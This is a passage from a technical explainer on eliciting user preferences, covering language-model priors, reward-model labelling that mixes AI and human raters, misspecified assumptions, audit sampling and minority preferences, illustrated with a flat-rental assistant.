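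*AutoElicit* (2024) was the closest existing method. It prompts a language model to play a domain expert and give a mean and a standard deviation for each weight. The version in the table combines the answers to 100 differently worded prompts. *Agentic-Priors* with personal facts was significantly more accurate than AutoElicit on three datasets (London trips, electric cars and beer) and less accurate on one (Swiss travel). AutoElicit was designed for ordinary prediction problems, such as diagnosing infections, and had to be adapted. Its prompts don't cover how much people like driving in general compared with walking, which may explain its poor result in London.

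AutoElicit was also overconfident. On six of the seven datasets, it did worse than the uninformed prior on log-loss, a measure that heavily penalises confident wrong predictions. *Agentic-Priors* did worse than the uninformed prior only for Chinese car buyers, and that difference could be due to chance.

Another test left out the prior and gave the same language model the user's past choices in its prompt. This was never significantly more accurate than updating a prior, and was up to 18 points less accurate.

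The advantage over the uninformed prior shrinks quickly as more choices are observed. On the three datasets where *Agentic-Priors* clearly beat AutoElicit, the accuracy advantage disappeared after one observed choice. On the Swiss travel, American car and credit card data, an advantage of two to four points remained at the end.

The researchers fitted hierarchical models to surveys of between two and 400 people to find how large a survey had to be to predict better than the language model's prior. By log-loss, the prior was worth about six surveyed users for Chinese cars, ten for Swiss travel and 38 for beer, with the other datasets in between. By accuracy, it was worth at most about six, except for beer, where it was worth about 65. A company that can survey 50 people should therefore usually do so. But these figures are for Qwen3-32B, a fairly small open model. Most of the other models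 tested did about as well, but none was larger, so the results don't show what the strongest models of 2026 could do.

The datasets are also public, and the Swiss one goes back to 2001. The model's training text may have included published estimates from them. If so, the prior would be less useful for a truly new product.

### Knowledge of the task and of the user

The fourth column of the table shows results when the prompt described only the task and a generic person, such as "a US car buyer". This prompt raised average accuracy across the seven datasets from 36% to 52%. Adding personal facts raised it only to 55%.

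Much of a choice's predictability comes from preferences that nearly everyone shares. People dislike paying more and travelling longer, and they would pay a few dozen francs, not a few hundred, to save an hour of travel. A language model can use this knowledge without any information about the person. Age, sex and income help much less in predicting how one person differs from another. Even in the survey-fitted model, personal facts improved accuracy by less than two points on five datasets, so the limitation is probably the facts themselves and not the language model's use of them.

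The exceptions were London trips and beer, where the facts included whether the person had a driving licence or free public transport, and whether they ever bought beer. A tenant's age is similarly unlikely to help the assistant much, but knowing that the tenant works from home probably would. On the credit card data, adding age, sex and income made the predictions worse by about three points, perhaps because the model gave them too much weight.

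### Why the stated ranges are too narrow

A prior also needs a measure of uncertainty. *Agentic-Priors* tried to get one by asking the language model for a plausible range for each amount. On the Swiss data, it had to make these ranges about 16 times as wide before the assistant learned as fast as it did with the fixed standard deviation of 1.

If the model's range is too narrow, the tenant's answers change the estimate too little. Suppose the model puts the value of ten minutes at £120 with a standard deviation of £10, but this tenant's true value is £240, and each answer measures it with a standard error of £80. Bayes' rule weights each source by one over its squared error, so after six answers that all point to £240, the answers have a combined weight of 6/80² and the model's estimate has a weight of 1/10². The combined estimate rises only to £130. If the model's standard deviation were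 £160 instead, it would rise to £235.

The results on real travellers followed this pattern. The prior with the stated ranges predicted choices better at the start than one with ranges 16 times as wide, but much worse after six observed choices. Its log-loss fell only from 0.88 to 0.84, while the wider prior's fell from 0.98 to 0.62.

The researchers also asked the model about each traveller eight times, with different wordings, and used the spread of the answers as the uncertainty. This raised accuracy before the first choice from 62.5% to 70.1%, but the prior was again too narrow to learn from. The spread reflected randomness in how the model generates text, which is far smaller than the differences between people. An assistant could use such a prior if it won't ask any questions, but it needs a wider one to learn from answers.

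One version of MAPLE is especially vulnerable to this problem. It asks the language model for a minimum and a maximum for each weight and gives no probability to values outside that range, so a range that is too narrow becomes a hard constraint.

### Deciding when to stop

An assistant whose prior is too narrow may also stop asking too early, because it predicts that each answer will reveal little. *VISTA* (Xu, Adams and colleagues, 2026) scores each remaining question by how much its answer should reveal about the user's answers to other questions, and stops when the best remaining score falls below a fixed fraction of the first question's score. The earlier rule, based on a penalty per question, required someone to decide how many bits a minute of the user's time is worth. VISTA requires a choice of fraction instead, which it sets using data from people who have already answered.

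VISTA adapts a language model to the user's values, but its prior comes from earlier respondents, not from a language model. In a test on American and British respondents to the World Values Survey, VISTA asked an average of about eight of the 131 questions and achieved 94% of the improvement that a person's full set of answers would have given. The first question gave 44% and the first two gave 70%. A standard adaptive questionnaire, which places people on a single scale, achieved at most 42% and stopped after about seven questions.

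The improvement behind these percentages was modest. VISTA was 1.65 percentage points more accurate than the standard method, which suggests that even the full questionnaire improved predictions by only about three points. The rule also worked less well on a second survey with different questions, where VISTA asked a quarter of the available questions and kept 63% of the improvement.

Letting a language model run the whole interview worked less well. In a simulation of food preferences, a language model that chose the questions and predicted the answers from its prompt achieved 26% of the possible improvement, compared with 85% for VISTA.

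### Sending some pairs to people and others to an AI rater

Language models are often trained with a reward model, which is trained on human ratings to score an AI system's outputs. The reward model's training data can include hundreds of thousands of comparisons. AI judgements are much cheaper than human ones, so developers have a strong reason to use AI raters wherever the two agree.

The first system of this kind, from 2022, divided the work between an AI model and people by subject. According to *A Comprehensive Survey of Reward Models* (2025), the model judged which answers were less harmful, and people judged which were more helpful. Newer methods divide the work by how predictable each judgment is.

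The simplest rule uses two thresholds. In *Towards Autopilot Labeling for Short Video Content Governance* (2026), a model estimates the probability that a video breaks a rule. The system accepts the model's label if the probability is very high or very low, and people label the videos in between. The researchers tried many pairs of thresholds and kept those that made the combined labels at least as good as human labels alone. The best pair left 38.2% of the videos to the model. They call this saving theoretical because they picked the thresholds after seeing the results. Whether a video breaks a rule is also a more objective question than which of two answers someone prefers.

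*CropReward* (2026) takes a more cautious approach to labelling 106,995 pairs of cropped photographs. Five AI judges vote on each pair, and how much they agree determines how many people look at it. People still give every final label, without seeing the votes, so the method only saves duplicate human labels.

Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *RLTHF*, go much further. Their method works in rounds:

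1. GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, labels every pair according to written criteria.
2. The program trains a reward model on these labels. For each pair, it calculates how far the labelled winner's score is above the loser's.
3. If the winner leads by a wide margin, the program keeps the AI label.
4. If the winner trails by an equally wide margin, the program reverses the label without asking anyone.
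5. People label the pairs in which the winner trails by slightly less than that.
6. The program trains a new reward model on the labels it trusts and the human ones, counting each human label four times, and then repeats the process.

A reward model can disagree with the labels it was trained on because it learns the patterns that most of them share. A label that contradicts thousands of similar ones gets a negative lead, which marks it as a probable mistake.

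On a dataset of conversations rated for helpfulness and harmlessness, this raised agreement with the reference labels from 74.7% to 89.6% using 6% of the human labels. On a dataset of summaries, agreement rose from 78.8% to 88.0% using 7%. Having humans label the same number of random pairs raised agreement by only about one or two points. For the 161,000 conversations, 6% is about 9,700 human labels. At a dollar per human label and a cent per AI label, the labeling cost would fall from $161,000 to around $11,000.

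The researchers then trained language models on each set of labels and compared them with a model that had no preference training. The table shows how often Claude 3.5 Sonnet, acting as judge, preferred the trained model.

| Labels | Conversations | Summaries |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o only | 49.2% | 59.2% |
| GPT-4o, with human labels on random pairs | 52.5% | 59.8% |
| RLTHF | 58.1% | 62.3% |
| All human | 55.7% | 60.2% |

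The method might need more than 6 or 7% of the labels with real raters, because the human labels in these experiments had been altered. Before the experiments, the researchers trained a reward model on the original human labels and reversed those that contradicted it, 25% for the conversations and 20% for the summaries. They treated these as mistakes, and training on the corrected labels did give better results according to the AI judge. But some of the reversed labels probably recorded differences of opinion, and removing those differences left preferences that a reward model can easily reproduce.

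Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, use human labels to find where the reward model fails. After each round, they test it on human-labelled pairs and collect up to eight similar, unchecked pairs for each one. If the reward model gave the right answer a probability *p* above one half, they collect 8 × (1 − *p*) pairs, rounded up, so a pair it got right with 90% confidence adds one new pair. Otherwise, they collect eight. Language models then label the new pairs, with similar human-labelled pairs in the prompt as examples.

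In a one-round test, filtering the data with language models alone improved the reward model's average benchmark score by 0.1 points, which could be chance. Human filtering improved it by 2.3 points. Showing the language models human-labelled examples raised the score by 0.9 points compared with using them without examples. This suggests that a modest number of human labels can be used to make AI labels more useful, as well as to correct them.

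### Choosing pairs by uncertainty

Even when people label every pair, a developer can save money by choosing which pairs to show them. As the first section described, two evenly matched options may differ in important ways that balance out, or they may not differ at all. The same problem arises in training reward models, and methods differ in how they handle it.

*Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) asks about pairs to which the reward model gives almost the same score. The last step of the method tested in *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026) instead picks the pairs with the largest difference in score. That paper found that random selection was hard to beat with modern language models, whereas Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos found that random pairs waste a small budget. The savings from careful selection seem to depend on the task and the model, so developers should test it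 against random selection before relying on it.

A reward model's score alone can't show why the model is unsure about a pair of responses. The pair may be unlike anything in the training data, or it may resemble many pairs on which people disagreed. Another label would help in the first case but add little in the second. *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) separates the two cases by measuring how far each pair is from the reward model's training data, and sends only the unfamiliar pairs to a slower, more capable AI judge. With the same number of calls to the judge, this was more accurate than sending random pairs. The same rule could be used to choose which pairs to send to people, although the study did not test that.

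*ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) calculates a lower and an upper bound for each answer's score and uses them to choose which answers to compare. An answer with bounds of 1 and 5 may be worth comparing with one with bounds of 3 and 4, even though its midpoint is lower, because it could be the better of the two.

*RewardUQ* (2026) compares methods for estimating a reward model's uncertainty and concludes that most earlier work would have done better to start from a model already tuned to score answers. Such a model contains background knowledge from earlier human ratings, much as a fitted prior does.

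### Principles that settle pairs in advance

Instead of labelling thousands of pairs, a person can write down what makes an answer good and have an AI rater apply those criteria. For the summaries, RLTHF's prompt listed six: essence, clarity, accuracy, purpose, conciseness and style. Earlier criteria generally counted for more, but the prompt set no fixed rules for trading them off. This is weaker than a strict priority ordering, but it is still enough to decide which summary is better in many pairs.

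If each summary either meets or fails each of the six criteria, there are 2⁶ = 64 possible kinds of summary and 2,016 pairs of different kinds. The table shows for how many of these pairs the criteria determine which summary is better, assuming that a summary's value is the sum of the weights of the criteria it meets.

| What the principles state | Pairs settled |
|---|---|
| Meeting a criterion is better than failing it | 665 (33%) |
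| A higher criterion also counts at least as much as any lower one | 1,652 (82%) |
| A higher criterion also outweighs all the lower ones together | 2,016 (100%) |

For the second row, the rater goes down the list and counts how many criteria each summary has met so far. If one summary is never behind, it wins whatever the exact weights are. A clear but long summary therefore beats a concise but unclear one, because clarity is higher on the list. The order does not settle the choice between a summary that only captures the essence and one that is only clear and accurate, because the second summary takes the lead at the third criterion. A person could usefully label pairs like this one. Real summaries of the same post often differ in only one or two ways, so the shares would be different in practice. The rater can also still misjudge whether a summary is accurate.

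Principles can be wrong or badly worded. RLTHF therefore asks people about fewer than 0.1% of the pairs, chosen from those on which the reward model most strongly agrees with the AI labels. If people disagree with many of these labels, the remedy is to rewrite the principles instead of correcting labels one at a time.

Written guidance also helps human raters. In the Skywork study, a language model described what a good answer to each question would need. Human filtering improved the reward model by 0.4 points when raters saw only the conversation and the two answers, so a quick human judgement is not always much better than an AI one. The improvement was 1.1 points when raters also saw the description, and 3.2 points when they could also use search engines and other tools.

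### When the AI rater's tastes pass for human ones

AI labels do little harm if their errors are random. Xu, Parmar and colleagues (2026), in *CoAct*, prove a result about adding AI labels to human ones. They compare how far a model falls short of the best possible one when trained on human labels alone and when trained on both:

$$\frac{\text{shortfall with human labels only}}{\text{shortfall with both}} \;\ge\; \sqrt{1 + \frac{N_{\text{AI}}\,(1 - 2\varepsilon)^2}{N_{\text{human}}}}$$

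Here *N* is the number of labels of each kind, and *ε* is the share of AI labels that are wrong. With 1,000 human labels and 10,000 AI labels, 20% of them wrong, the ratio is at least 2.1, so the AI labels more than halve the shortfall.

The proof assumes that errors are equally likely in either direction. An AI rater that always favours longer answers violates this assumption, and a reward model trained on 10,000 of its labels will learn to favour length. In RLTHF, the program can find an isolated mistake because it doesn't fit the pattern in the other labels, but a mistake the rater makes every time is part of the pattern. Agreement on the conversations rose only from 75.0% to 75.7% over five rounds without human labels, but reached 87.7% with them.

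The evidence for one such bias is clearer in reward models, which often learn from AI labels. The RM-Bench benchmark tests whether they prefer a correct answer to a wrong one when the correct answer's style is more attractive, equally attractive or less attractive. Liu and colleagues report that one leading model with 70 billion parameters was right 92%, 80% and 54% of the time, respectively, so it did little better than guessing when the wrong answer had the more attractive style. The best model trained only on their curated data scored 97%, 95% and 87%, so better data can remove much of the bias.

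Asking an AI rater the same question repeatedly doesn't reveal its biases. CoAct generates several solutions to each problem and keeps the model's own labels when most of the solutions agree. It sends the other problems to an outside labeller. Because a model can be consistently wrong, it also sends some problems on which the solutions agree but which are unlike any the model is known to have solved. In one test on school mathematics, this raised accuracy from 23.5% to 43.6%, while choosing pairs at random raised it to 34.6%. Agreement is evidence of correctness in mathematics because independent attempts are more likely to agree on a right answer than on the same wrong one, but on questions of taste it shows only that the model's preferences are stable.

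Researchers have even used AI labels to estimate how much people disagree. *Judging with Confidence* (2025) trains AI raters to predict what share of people would prefer each answer. Few datasets have enough human labels per pair to estimate these shares, so the study uses another language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to produce ten labels for each of 5,000 prompts. In *Agentic-Priors*, however, repeated answers from one model varied far less than people's answers do. A rater trained this way may therefore learn how often Gemini changes its answer, which may not match how often people disagree. *When to Ask a Question* (Park, Donahue and Raghavan, 2026) also warns that guessing preferences from what is common tends to favour majority tastes.

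It is harder to show that language models know the tastes of some countries better than others. *Agentic-Priors* gained 19 points for American car buyers and only 7 for Chinese ones, although both groups answered the same questionnaire. But the model fitted to a survey also gained much less in China, 14 points compared with 31 in the United States. The language model achieved similar shares of the survey's gain in the two countries, 61% in the United States and 53% in China. Chinese buyers' choices may have been harder to predict.

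The most direct check is to show people a random sample of the pairs on which the AI rater is confident. If the rater is wrong about one in 20, a sample of 300 should contain about 15 mistakes. Several people should judge each pair, since a single person's label is often wrong too. At a dollar per judgement and three people per pair, this would cost $900, less than a tenth of the cost of the human labels in the RLTHF example.

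## When the assumption is wrong

An assistant that assumes shorter commutes are better never asks whether a tenant would rather live 20 or 40 minutes from work at the same rent. Some tenants enjoy reading on the train and would choose 40, but the assistant won't find this out because it has skipped the one question that would test its assumption directly. The main weakness of using background knowledge to save questions is that a wrong assumption can lead the assistant to skip the question whose answer would correct it.

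### A tenant who likes the train

We can add a third type of tenant, the "reader", to the time-saver and the money-saver. The reader's commute weight is −1, so ten more minutes on the train are worth £100 a month to them.

The assistant could ask a trade-off question, such as whether the user prefers flat A or flat B, which costs £200 more but is 20 minutes closer to work. Readers pick flat A 98% of the time and money-savers 73% of the time, so the two types are hard to tell apart. A direct question is a choice between two flats that differ only in commute, 20 minutes or 40. Readers pick the 40-minute flat 88% of the time, money-savers 27% and time-savers 2%.

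The table shows how many answers the assistant needs before it is 95% sure that the tenant is a reader, if the tenant always gives a reader's most likely answer. The prior divides the remaining probability equally between the other two types.

| Prior probability of a reader | Trade-off questions only | Direct questions only |
|---|---|---|
| One third (no assumption) | 10 | 3 |
| 1% (soft prior) | 24 | 6 |
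| 0 (hard constraint) | Never | Never |

With the hard constraint, the starting probability is zero, and it stays zero when Bayes' rule multiplies it by the probability of each answer. More answers make the error worse, because after ten choices of flat A the assistant is almost certain that the tenant is a money-saver, and it will recommend the nearer of any two equally cheap flats.

With the soft prior, the assistant needs three extra answers if it asks direct questions, but 14 extra if it asks only about trade-offs. An assistant that uses a soft prior but still skips every dominated pair therefore loses much of the prior's benefit.

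The trade-off answers do contain a hint that something is wrong. A money-saver would pick flat A ten times in a row only 4% of the time, so this tenant is more consistent than the model predicts. But a money-saver who answers very carefully would give the same answers.

### Wrong questions and wrong conclusions

Misspecification is a mismatch between the assumed form of a person's preferences and their real form. Tang, Sloman and Kaski (2025), in *Representative, Informative, and De-Amplifying*, point out that it does damage twice when a system chooses its own questions, because the system uses the same model to choose the questions and to interpret the answers.

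Suppose a tenant values a second and a third room at £150 a month each and has no use for any more. The assistant wrongly assumes that every room adds the same amount. Under that assumption, the best way to measure the value of a room is to compare flats with very different numbers of rooms, because any error is spread over many rooms. The assistant compares one room with six, learns that the five extra rooms are worth £300 in total, and concludes that each is worth £60. It then advises the tenant against paying £100 a month more for a third room, so the tenant loses £50 a month. If it had compared two rooms with three, it would have valued the third room correctly at £150, even with the same wrong assumption.

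Tang and colleagues split the average error of a system's predictions into three parts:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\hat f - f^*)^2\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[(\bar f - f^*)^2\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[(\hat f - \bar f)^2\big] + 2\,\mathbb{E}\big[(\bar f - f^*)(\hat f - \bar f)\big]$$

Here *f*\* is the truth, *f̄* is the best approximation that the assumed form allows, and *f̂* is what the system has learned. The averages are over the cases the system will face in use. More answers cannot reduce the first part. The second depends on which questions the system asks, and the third is negative if the two kinds of error tend to cancel. If all the flats on the market have two or three rooms, a straight line fits this tenant's preferences perfectly, so the first and third parts are zero. The whole error then comes from asking about the wrong flats.

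Tang and colleagues tested several ways of choosing measurements when the model was wrong. When the model fitted a straight line to a curve, a rule that combined information gain with similarity to the cases the system would later face beat both information gain alone and random selection. In a test of locating the source of a signal, choosing by information gain made the predictions slightly worse as measurements accumulated. Their full method, which also looks for measurements whose errors are likely to cancel, did best in all three experiments. In two of them it chose the least representative measurements of any method, so asking typical questions is not the only way to guard against a wrong model.

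### Surveys tuned to a guess

A model can have the right form but start from a bad guess about the size of a weight. In *D-efficient or deficient?*, Walker, Wang and colleagues (2018) studied how bad the guess can be before it does harm. They simulated surveys that estimate the value of an hour of travel time by asking people to choose between two trips that differ in time and cost.

Walker and colleagues compared ten sets of questions, each with 200 choices. Some were random, and some were orthogonal, meaning that time and cost varied independently. Others were tuned to give the most precise estimate if an hour was worth about $20, a typical figure for the United States. They then varied the true value of an hour from $0 to $100 and measured how precise the estimates were.

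The tuned questions did best when the true value was between $10 and $30, so the guess could be off by up to half in either direction. Most of the other sets did nearly as well in that range. Below $5 and above $40, the tuned questions were the least precise of the main sets. The table shows roughly where precision fell sharply.

| Questions | Assumed value of an hour | Precision collapses at about |
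|---|---|---|
| Tuned to a single value | $20 | $50 |
| Tuned to a narrow range | $20, standard deviation $6 | $50 |
| Tuned to a wide range | $20, standard deviation $12 | $80 |
| Random | None | $80 |
| Orthogonal | None | $80 |

The tuned questions fail because they are all close calls for someone who values an hour at $20. A typical one asks whether the person would pay $10 to save half an hour. Someone who values an hour at $60 and someone who values it at $80 would both say yes to nearly all of these questions, so you can't distinguish the two by their answers.

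The best set overall was the orthogonal one with most of the dominated pairs removed. Walker and colleagues found that they had to keep pairs that tied on time or cost to avoid biased estimates. The set was nearly as precise as the tuned questions around $20 and the most robust above $50. It relies on monotonicity, here the assumption that people like to save time and money, which was safe in this test. It doesn't rely on a guess about how much they would pay to save an hour, which was risky.

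Using a pilot survey to improve the guess doesn't always help. Walker and colleagues simulated using the first 50 or 200 of 1,000 responses to tune the remaining questions. This did worse for moderate values of time, and better for extreme ones, than giving all 1,000 people an untuned set without dominated pairs. Continual updating may work better. They cite an earlier study in which questions updated throughout the survey did as well as questions tuned to the true values. An assistant that revises its prior after every answer may see a similar benefit, as long as its prior doesn't rule out the truth.

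The simulation had only two attributes and assumed that everyone valued time equally. Walker and colleagues also tested a more complicated Danish survey about when people leave for work. Precision fell there too as the true weights moved away from the guesses, and some standard errors tripled. However, random questions did about as badly for two of the four attributes, so the case for using random questions is weaker in complicated surveys.

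### When careful selection does no better than chance

Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2024), in *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation*, examined when it stops being worthwhile to choose questions adaptively. They simulated people answering up to 50 comparison questions about options with 3 to 15 attributes. One adaptive method selected the pair closest to the boundary between the two answers, and another used Houlsby and colleagues' version of information gain. The researchers compared both methods with random questions by measuring how well the resulting model, always a weighted sum, predicted each person's choices on 1,000 new pairs.

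In the first set of simulations, people changed their preferences partway through. Some went from using many attributes to using only one, some did the reverse, and some switched to new weights. With five attributes and a change after ten questions, the information-gain method usually recovered quickly. For example, when people simplified to their most important attribute, it was doing better than random questions again within ten more questions. With ten attributes and a change after 20 or 30 questions, both adaptive methods often did no better than random questions for the rest of the session, and sometimes did worse, because their earlier questions had been selected to refine an estimate that was no longer correct.

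In the second set, people didn't use a weighted sum. Adaptive questions still helped if only a few attributes interacted, as when a patient's number of children matters more if the patient is young. The advantage shrank as people relied on more attributes that the model didn't include. It almost vanished when people followed a short series of if-then rules, and with few attributes the adaptive methods were sometimes worse than asking random questions.

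The third set compared two kinds of noise. In one, people had fixed weights but made errors when comparing the totals, much as the Bradley-Terry model assumes. The information-gain method beat random questions even when these errors were large. In the other, people's weights varied randomly from question to question. Adaptive selection then had little or no advantage unless the variation was small, probably because adaptive methods favour pairs whose large differences nearly cancel out, so a small change in the weights can reverse a person's choice.

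In these results, adaptive selection mostly beat or tied random questions, and it lost mainly when preferences changed late and there were many attributes. A tie can also have a harmless cause. *Random Is Hard to Beat* attributes its result partly to how much language models have already learned before preference training begins, which leaves little for careful selection to add. That study tested one selection strategy on models with at most seven billion parameters.

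### How often people change their answers

The simulations don't show how unstable real people's preferences are. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, measured this by asking people which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney. Each session had 60 pairs of patients, and people took part in up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six pairs came up in every session, with the patients and their attributes in a different order. The analysis covers 19 people in a first study and 52 in a second.

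When nearly everyone chose the same patient, people went against their own usual answer 1% of the time or less. On controversial pairs, Boerstler and colleagues put the average at around 10 to 18%, and the three controversial pairs in the second study had rates between 12 and 14%. Haste doesn't seem to be the reason, since on one of these pairs people took an average of 13.7 seconds to give their less usual answer and 9.1 seconds to give their usual one. Answers changed most often when the person's estimated weights made the two patients nearly equal, as the Bradley-Terry model predicts.

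If people were inconsistent only on close calls, adaptive questions would still work well, as they did in the simulations with this kind of noise. But a person's weights may also change between sessions. Boerstler and colleagues fitted a separate model to each session and compared the models' predictions for all possible pairs of patients. In the second study, two models of the same person made the same prediction for 83% of pairs, compared with 78% for models of two different people. Part of the disagreement comes from fitting a model to only 60 answers. When simulated people followed a fixed priority ordering without errors, their models made the same prediction 89% of the time. Real people were only somewhat less consistent.

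In a later, larger study, *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) analysed 404 people who completed three to five sessions. On average, participants changed their answers to repeated pairs 6 to 20% of the time, and more often when the pair involved more trade-offs. Models fitted to different sessions agreed slightly less the further apart the sessions were. These figures may understate the problem, because 1,410 people started the study and the least committed probably dropped out or failed the attention checks.

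The averages hide large differences between people. About 150 people were more stable than the median in both their answers and their fitted models, and about as many were less stable on both. A Bradley-Terry model trained on each person's own answers had an error rate 16 percentage points higher in the unstable group. In that group, errors also tended to increase with the number of questions since training. Many of the stable people relied more and more on their most important attribute, a gradual version of the simplification in the 2024 simulations.

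How an assistant should respond depends on why people's answers change. If they are working out what they want, it should give more weight to recent answers, or even discard the first few. If they are getting tired and ignoring attributes they care about, the early answers are better. Keswani and colleagues conclude that choices alone can't distinguish these cases, so an assistant would have to ask people for their reasons.

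### Wider priors and several model forms

The simplest protection against a wrong assumption is to make it with less confidence. In Walker and colleagues' test, doubling the standard deviation of the guess moved the point of collapse from about $50 to $80. Another protection is to assume that people's answers are noisier. *Characterizing the robustness of Bayesian adaptive experimental designs to active learning bias* (2022) reports that models that assume more variation in the answers suffer less bias when they are used to select the questions. This may be because their estimates narrow more slowly, which keeps the questions more varied. The drawback is that more questions are needed when the original assumption was right.

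A wide prior over weights doesn't help if a weighted sum is the wrong form. The assistant can then divide its belief between several forms. van Cranenburgh and Collins (2019), in *New software tools for creating stated choice experimental designs*, do this for weighted sums and regret minimisation. In their regret model, people compare each option with every other one and add up the shortfalls:

$$R(x) = \sum_{y \ne x}\, \sum_{m} \max\big(0,\; w_m(y_m - x_m)\big)$$

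They then tend to choose the option with the least regret. Suppose a tenant values ten minutes at exactly £100 and sees three flats.

| Flat | Rent | Commute | Weighted sum | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | £1,000 | 40 minutes | −14 | 3 |
| G | £1,100 | 30 minutes | −14 | 2 |
| B | £1,200 | 20 minutes | −14 | 3 |

A weighted sum gives each of the three flats a one in three chance of being chosen, while regret minimisation gives flat G, the compromise, a 58% chance. But with only two flats, the difference in regret equals the difference in the weighted sum, so the two models make identical predictions. An assistant that only asks tenants to compare two flats could therefore never discover that a tenant prefers compromises, and would have to show three flats at once to find out.

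van Cranenburgh and Collins designed questions about travelling by bus, train or car, and calculated how precisely the answers would reveal people's weights. Questions designed for regret were about 20% less efficient than the right questions if people really used a weighted sum. The opposite mistake cost more than a third. One set designed for both models lost only 3% and 7% compared with the best specialised sets, which is cheap insurance.

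A mixture of models protects against a wrong assumption only if it includes a better alternative. Keswani and colleagues suggest combining weighted sums with if-then rules, or allowing attributes to interact but keeping the interactions near zero unless the answers support them. They note that choosing good questions efficiently becomes harder as the range of models grows.

### Auditing skipped questions

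The remaining protection is to ask some of the skipped questions anyway, chosen at random. If a share *p* of the skipped questions would contradict the assumption, the chance that *n* random audits find at least one contradiction is

$$1 - (1-p)^n$$

For *p* = 5%, 58 audits give a chance of 94.9% and 59 give 95.2%. The number needed is roughly three divided by *p*.

| Share of skipped questions that would contradict the assumption | Audits for a 95% chance of finding one |
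|---|---|
| 20% | 14 |
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |

Nobody looking for a flat wants to answer 59 questions that seem to have obvious answers, so the assistant can ask 59 tenants one each. This works equally well whether every tenant breaks the assumption on 5% of pairs or 5% of tenants break it on every pair. It shows that the assumption is unreliable but doesn't identify all the tenants it fails. To find them all, the assistant would have to ask every tenant about the commute.

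One contradiction is not enough to reject an assumption, because people sometimes answer clear questions wrongly by mistake. If they do so 1% of the time, 59 audits have a 45% chance of producing at least one false contradiction, even when the assumption is always true. At a little under 3%, the rate at which Bliemer and colleagues' respondents chose dominated routes, the chance rises to about 81%.

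One solution is to count contradictions. With a 1% slip rate, a perfect assumption produces contradictions in 1% of audits, and an assumption that fails on 5% of skipped questions produces them in 5.9%. To tell the two assumptions apart, the assistant could run 130 audits and reject the assumption if it finds four or more contradictions. It would then detect the bad assumption 95% of the time and reject the perfect one about 4% of the time.

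Asking again takes fewer questions. If the assistant follows up each contradiction with a similar question and counts only the contradictions that the tenant confirms, 60 audits and three or four follow-ups give the same 95% chance of detection. The risk of a false alarm is below 1%, provided the tenant's slips on the two questions are independent. To make independence more likely, the assistant should change the flats and their layout in the follow-up, since a tenant who has misread "minutes from work" once may do so again.

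Follow-ups work less well for answers that the assistant inferred from earlier ones, because some of these are close calls. If tenants depart from their usual answer 14% of the time, as people did on one of the controversial kidney pairs, they will do so twice in a row about 2% of the time. Sixty audits would then have about a 70% chance of producing at least one confirmed false contradiction. The assistant should therefore analyse audits of inferred answers separately from audits of dominated pairs, and expect more contradictions among the inferred answers.

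Random questions also have a theoretical justification. Tang and colleagues prove an upper limit on a system's error that is proportional to the largest ratio of any case's frequency in use to its frequency among the questions. If the system never asks about some kind of case that comes up in use, the ratio is infinite and the limit is useless. If the assistant draws one question in ten at random from the choices the tenant will face, the ratio can't exceed ten. Tang and colleagues don't know how close this limit is to the actual error, so it doesn't show that 10% is the right share.

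Once a tenant confirms a contradiction, the assistant should start asking that tenant the related questions it had been skipping. It also needs a model it can revise based on the answers, such as a soft prior or the correctable rules used in theory refinement.

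## When people disagree about the assumption

Audits can show that an assumption is false, but some assumptions are contested. Most tenants may put fire safety before rent while a large minority don't, so more evidence won't settle whether an assistant should rely on that assumption. People can also dispute whether an assumption should guide decisions even when it correctly describes their own choices. For example, landlords may tend to pick tenants who resemble them, but many would object to software that did the same.

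### A 70/30 split that looks unanimous

Suppose a housing association wants to know what the 1,000 tenants of an estate think of a renovation that would raise every flat's fire-safety grade from 4 to 5 and every rent by £300 a month. For 700 tenants, an extra grade is worth £500 a month, so at these rents they choose as if safety always came first. The other 300 trade safety off against rent and value an extra grade at £100 a month.

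If the assistant assumes that tenants put safety first, it fills in their answers instead of asking. The association then reads that 1,000 tenants want the renovation and nobody objects. A majority vote would have approved the plan anyway, but an association that knew about the 300 might have left some buildings at grade 4 and let tenants swap.

An accurate prior doesn't prevent this. Suppose the assistant's prior gives each tenant a 70% chance of wanting the renovation, which matches the actual split. If the assistant records the most likely answer for each tenant, it still records 1,000 yeses. It could report an expected split of 700 to 300 instead, but it couldn't identify which tenants were on which side.

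Skipping the question also saves less than it seems, because even a clear majority can leave each person's answer hard to predict. When the answers to a two-option question split 70/30, their entropy is 0.88 bits, close to the 1 bit of a coin toss, compared with 0.08 bits when 99% of people give the same answer.

A developer who trains one reward model on ratings from people who disagree faces the same problem. Shapira, Xiong and Singh, in *Multi-Objective and Pluralist Human Alignment of AI Models*, argue that the model reduces the disagreement to a majority compromise. They propose learning a set of reward functions in which the share that prefers an answer matches the share of raters who prefer it. With ten functions, seven would favour the renovation and three would oppose it. The method doesn't require knowing which rater belongs to which group, but it can only preserve disagreements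 that the raters had a chance to express.

### One question to each tenant

The assistant can sort the tenants into the two groups with one question each if the groups answer it differently. The table compares three prices for a flat that is one grade safer, using the Bradley-Terry formula.

| Extra rent | Safety-first tenants accept | Other tenants accept | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| £100 | 98% | 50% | 0.25 bits |
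| £300 | 88% | 12% | 0.40 bits |
| £500 | 50% | 2% | 0.20 bits |

The best price is midway between the values that the two groups put on a grade. If tenants never made mistakes, one answer from each at £300 would be enough to sort all 1,000 correctly. But here 12% of each group answer like the other group, which is close to the rate at which people went against their own usual answer on controversial kidney pairs. The assistant therefore gets 652 acceptances and 348 refusals, and puts 120 tenants in the wrong group.

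That is still much better than the 300 it gets wrong by skipping the question. Skipping misrepresents every member of the minority and nobody else, whereas noise misplaces 12% of each group.

Noise pulls the totals towards an even split, here from 70/30 to 65/35. If the association knows the error rate *e*, it can correct them:

$$\text{true share} = \frac{\text{observed share} - e}{1 - 2e} = \frac{0.652 - 0.12}{0.76} = 0.70$$

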